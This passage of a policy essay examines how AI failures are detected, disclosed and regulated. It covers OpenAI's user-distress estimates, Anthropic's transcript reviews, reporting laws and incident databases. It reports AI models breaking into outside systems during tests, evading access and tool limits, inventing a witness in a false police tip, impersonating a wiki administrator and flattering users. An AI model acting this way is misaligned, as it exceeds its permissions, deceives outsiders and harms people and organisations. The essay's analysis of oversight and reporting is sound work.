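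Developers can see much more of what happens in their consumer apps. OpenAI normally keeps a user's chats until the user deletes them, and can train on them unless the user opts out. It also collects user ratings and monitors chats automatically. In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI used its data to estimate how many people show signs of distress in a given week. The last column scales those estimates to a billion users, assuming the shares haven't changed.

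| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

These are counts of people at risk, many of whom probably received sensible answers. Such rare conditions are also hard to measure. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion healthy users as psychotic or manic would raise a million false alarms, more than the 700,000 people it was supposed to find. Experts who read the same conversation can also disagree about whether the model failed. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge its models' answers agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

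Still, nobody could produce even rough figures like these for business customers with zero data retention. The estimates also give some idea of how few cases reach the public. By November 2025, reporters at The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 560,000 people showed possible psychosis or mania in a single week. If ChatGPT made matters worse for even one in a thousand of them, that would be 560 people, more than ten times as many as the reporters found over a much longer period.

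Users are poor at reporting these failures. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise has no reason to complain about it, and may give it a thumbs-up. In the experiments on flattery, people thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. A person having a delusion is even less likely to report that the chatbot is encouraging it. A relative is often the first to notice a problem, but may not know that the conversations exist. Adam Raine's parents found his chatbot conversations on his phone after he died.

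Once relatives find a conversation, they have fewer reasons than a bank to keep it private. They may want to warn other families, and a journalist can understand the transcript without technical help. In the United States, the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 also makes it illegal for companies to ban honest consumer reviews in standard contracts with individuals.

Courts can force a developer to hand over conversations that no user has complained about. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. An earlier order in the same case had required OpenAI to keep chats even if users deleted them. OpenAI said this order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention, so the order preserved evidence about consumers that would have been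 deleted for many businesses. It also seriously harmed the privacy of people who had deliberately deleted their chats.

### Failures inside the developer

When a model misbehaves in a developer's own tests, the developer can find out without waiting for a complaint, because it has the transcripts and employs people who can understand them. But somebody has to decide to search the transcripts, and outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone has.

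In July 2026, OpenAI's disclosure of its own accident, the Hugging Face attack, prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, explains that this search missed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August while assembling records for METR, an outside assessor, so preparing for the assessment helped uncover the break-in before METR had read anything.

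Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. The size of the search is reassuring, although a Claude model might overlook some of the same things as the Claude model it is reviewing.

Less serious cases became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a fee or access token requirement to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

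Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model wrote a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder, claiming that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model may therefore have followed its literal instructions even though it invented a witness account.

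A false tip that Anthropic's Claude sent to police went to spam and never reached homicide detectives. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned an AI had written it only when Anthropic told them. An officer who read it would have seen an ordinary message from a member of the public. Outsiders who receive something from an agent may therefore have evidence of a failure without being able to recognise it.

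Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called this "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and for the first 72 Anthropic didn't know about the tip. Faster reporting could have shortened the delay by at most nine days, so most of the improvement would have to come from searching transcripts sooner.

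The October report also leaves out the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. Readers would need this information to judge how common such behaviour is. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police identified themselves, and CBS News covered their statement in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) before Anthropic's report came out.

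Anthropic hasn't finished its review and plans to publish new cases as it finds them. That could make its models look worse than those of a developer that doesn't search, or that searches and says nothing. If customers punish the developer that admits the most failures, developers have a reason not to report them. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and in some of their edits they pretended to be its administrator. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) says that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

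A developer could face legal risk for not looking for failures. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes an American case from 1932 about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo put at risk without one. A similar argument could apply to reviewing transcripts. If reviewing each of Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts cost five cents, reviewing them all would cost $460,000. A developer that skipped such a review couldn't necessarily defend itself by showing that its competitors had skipped it too.

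Kierans and colleagues also argue that careful records can protect a developer. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that a company can significantly reduce its liability by documenting well how it manages risk. This partly answers the worry that testing creates evidence for an injured user's lawyer, at least for developers that act on what they find. The records still hurt a developer that found a danger and released the model anyway.

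### What the law makes developers report

Three laws require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Models covered | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers' models, with a threshold like California's |
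| Incidents covered | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer | Similar to California's |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
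| What the public sees | Reports are generally confidential | Reports are confidential; the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 | Annual reports from a new state office |

California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It counts a model's deception only if the model used it to undermine the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

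Most of the failures in the earlier examples fall far below these thresholds. Rewriting a test, inventing a police tip and deleting one company's database don't qualify. A single suicide after months of sycophantic answers probably wouldn't qualify in California, because the law's categories concern loss of control, stolen weights and catastrophes. It might qualify under the EU's law, which covers incidents that indirectly lead to a death, but only if the developer accepted that its model had contributed. Even the Hugging Face attack might not have counted in California, since nobody was hurt and it happened during a test.

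The thresholds for computing power could also leave out capable models. If a developer trained an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the model could fall outside the American laws without being any safer. The EU's threshold is more flexible. Kierans and colleagues point out that the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its reach, which the law presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

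California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If the police tip had been serious enough to qualify, Anthropic would have met the deadline despite taking 81 days in all. A developer that doesn't search its transcripts has nothing to report. California partly makes up for this by protecting some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kierans and colleagues warn that without such rules, regulators could remain unaware of models that companies use internally.

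Confidential reports are easier to obtain, because a developer that reports won't immediately lose customers. But customers can't respond to failures they don't know about. In the first example, a confidential report would inform officials of a failure without changing the 2.1% chance that it becomes public, so it would affect the developer's incentives only if the officials acted on it. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of its law, far less than the $500 million that publicity would cost in that example. The EU's fines can be far larger, up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

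The White House has asked for reports of much smaller incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) revealed on 9 October that the administration was requiring AI companies to report incidents after the cases involving government systems. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), the State Department said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and this prompted the directive. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the president's new AI task force as warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A task force generally can't create fines by itself, but the government can pressure a developer in other ways, such as through its purchases.

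Older laws cover some ordinary failures that the AI laws don't. Under EU data protection law, accidentally destroying personal data counts as a breach, and a company normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An agent that deleted the records of 40,000 customers could trigger this duty. But the deployer would usually have to make the report, and data regulators don't routinely count breaches by AI model, so ten companies could each report a deletion without anyone noticing that the same model had caused them all.

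### What incident databases can show

Public databases are meant to collect AI failures. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors choose what to include, relying mainly on published reports. Its entries include the Replit deletion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to find and summarise incidents in the news. Both therefore depend on failures that have already passed all four stages.

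*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, is an AI-generated summary of the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The monitor lists them under 1 September, although they took place between April and July. The entry covers three organisations, because Anthropic hadn't yet disclosed the fourth break-in. Using the listing dates to study when models misbehave would therefore partly measure when the news appeared.

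These databases can show that a kind of failure is possible and provide examples to test against, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Models might have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them and more journalists were writing about them. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since a developer that publishes its failures will have more entries than one that hides them. Comparisons between business and consumer use are also skewed, because a grieving family is more likely than a bank to talk to a reporter.

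Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear in both. The first database caught 60 of the second's 200, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all incidents, the total must be

300 / 0.3 = 1,000.

This works only if appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news coverage, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. If the overlap were 150 incidents instead of 60, the estimate would fall to 400. An incident that a bank has kept secret has no chance of appearing in either list, so the estimate leaves it out.

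### How much goes unreported in other fields

There seems to be no good estimate of the share of AI failures that go unreported. Other fields have produced estimates, usually by checking how many of the cases in a more complete record had been reported.

Users may not connect a harm with a consumer chatbot, just as patients may not connect a symptom with a medicine. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Trained staff also under-report. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' medical records and found that staff hadn't reported 86% of the events that harmed patients, most often because they didn't think they needed to report them.

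Hacking is a closer comparison for businesses. In 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the servers of Hive, a criminal group that locked companies' files and demanded ransoms, and could see whom the group had attacked. Only about 20% of the victims had told law enforcement, even though they had all noticed the harm and knew its cause.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI. A chatbot's harms may be harder to recognise than a drug's, because doctors know which side effects to look for, but chatbot conversations leave a transcript that can be checked. The same method would still work for AI. A group of companies could let an independent team review every step of 10,000 agent tasks, then check how many of the failures it found had already reached the developer. If the team found 50 failures and the developer already knew of five, 90% had gone unreported. OpenAI or Anthropic could do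 something similar with a random sample of consumer chats, with clinicians judging the answers.

Aviation gets more people to report mistakes by protecting those who do. Pilots can send accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. A similar service for AI could name the model but not the bank, which would spare the bank embarrassment and still warn the developer's other customers. OpenAI's publicity clause would need an exception for such reports.
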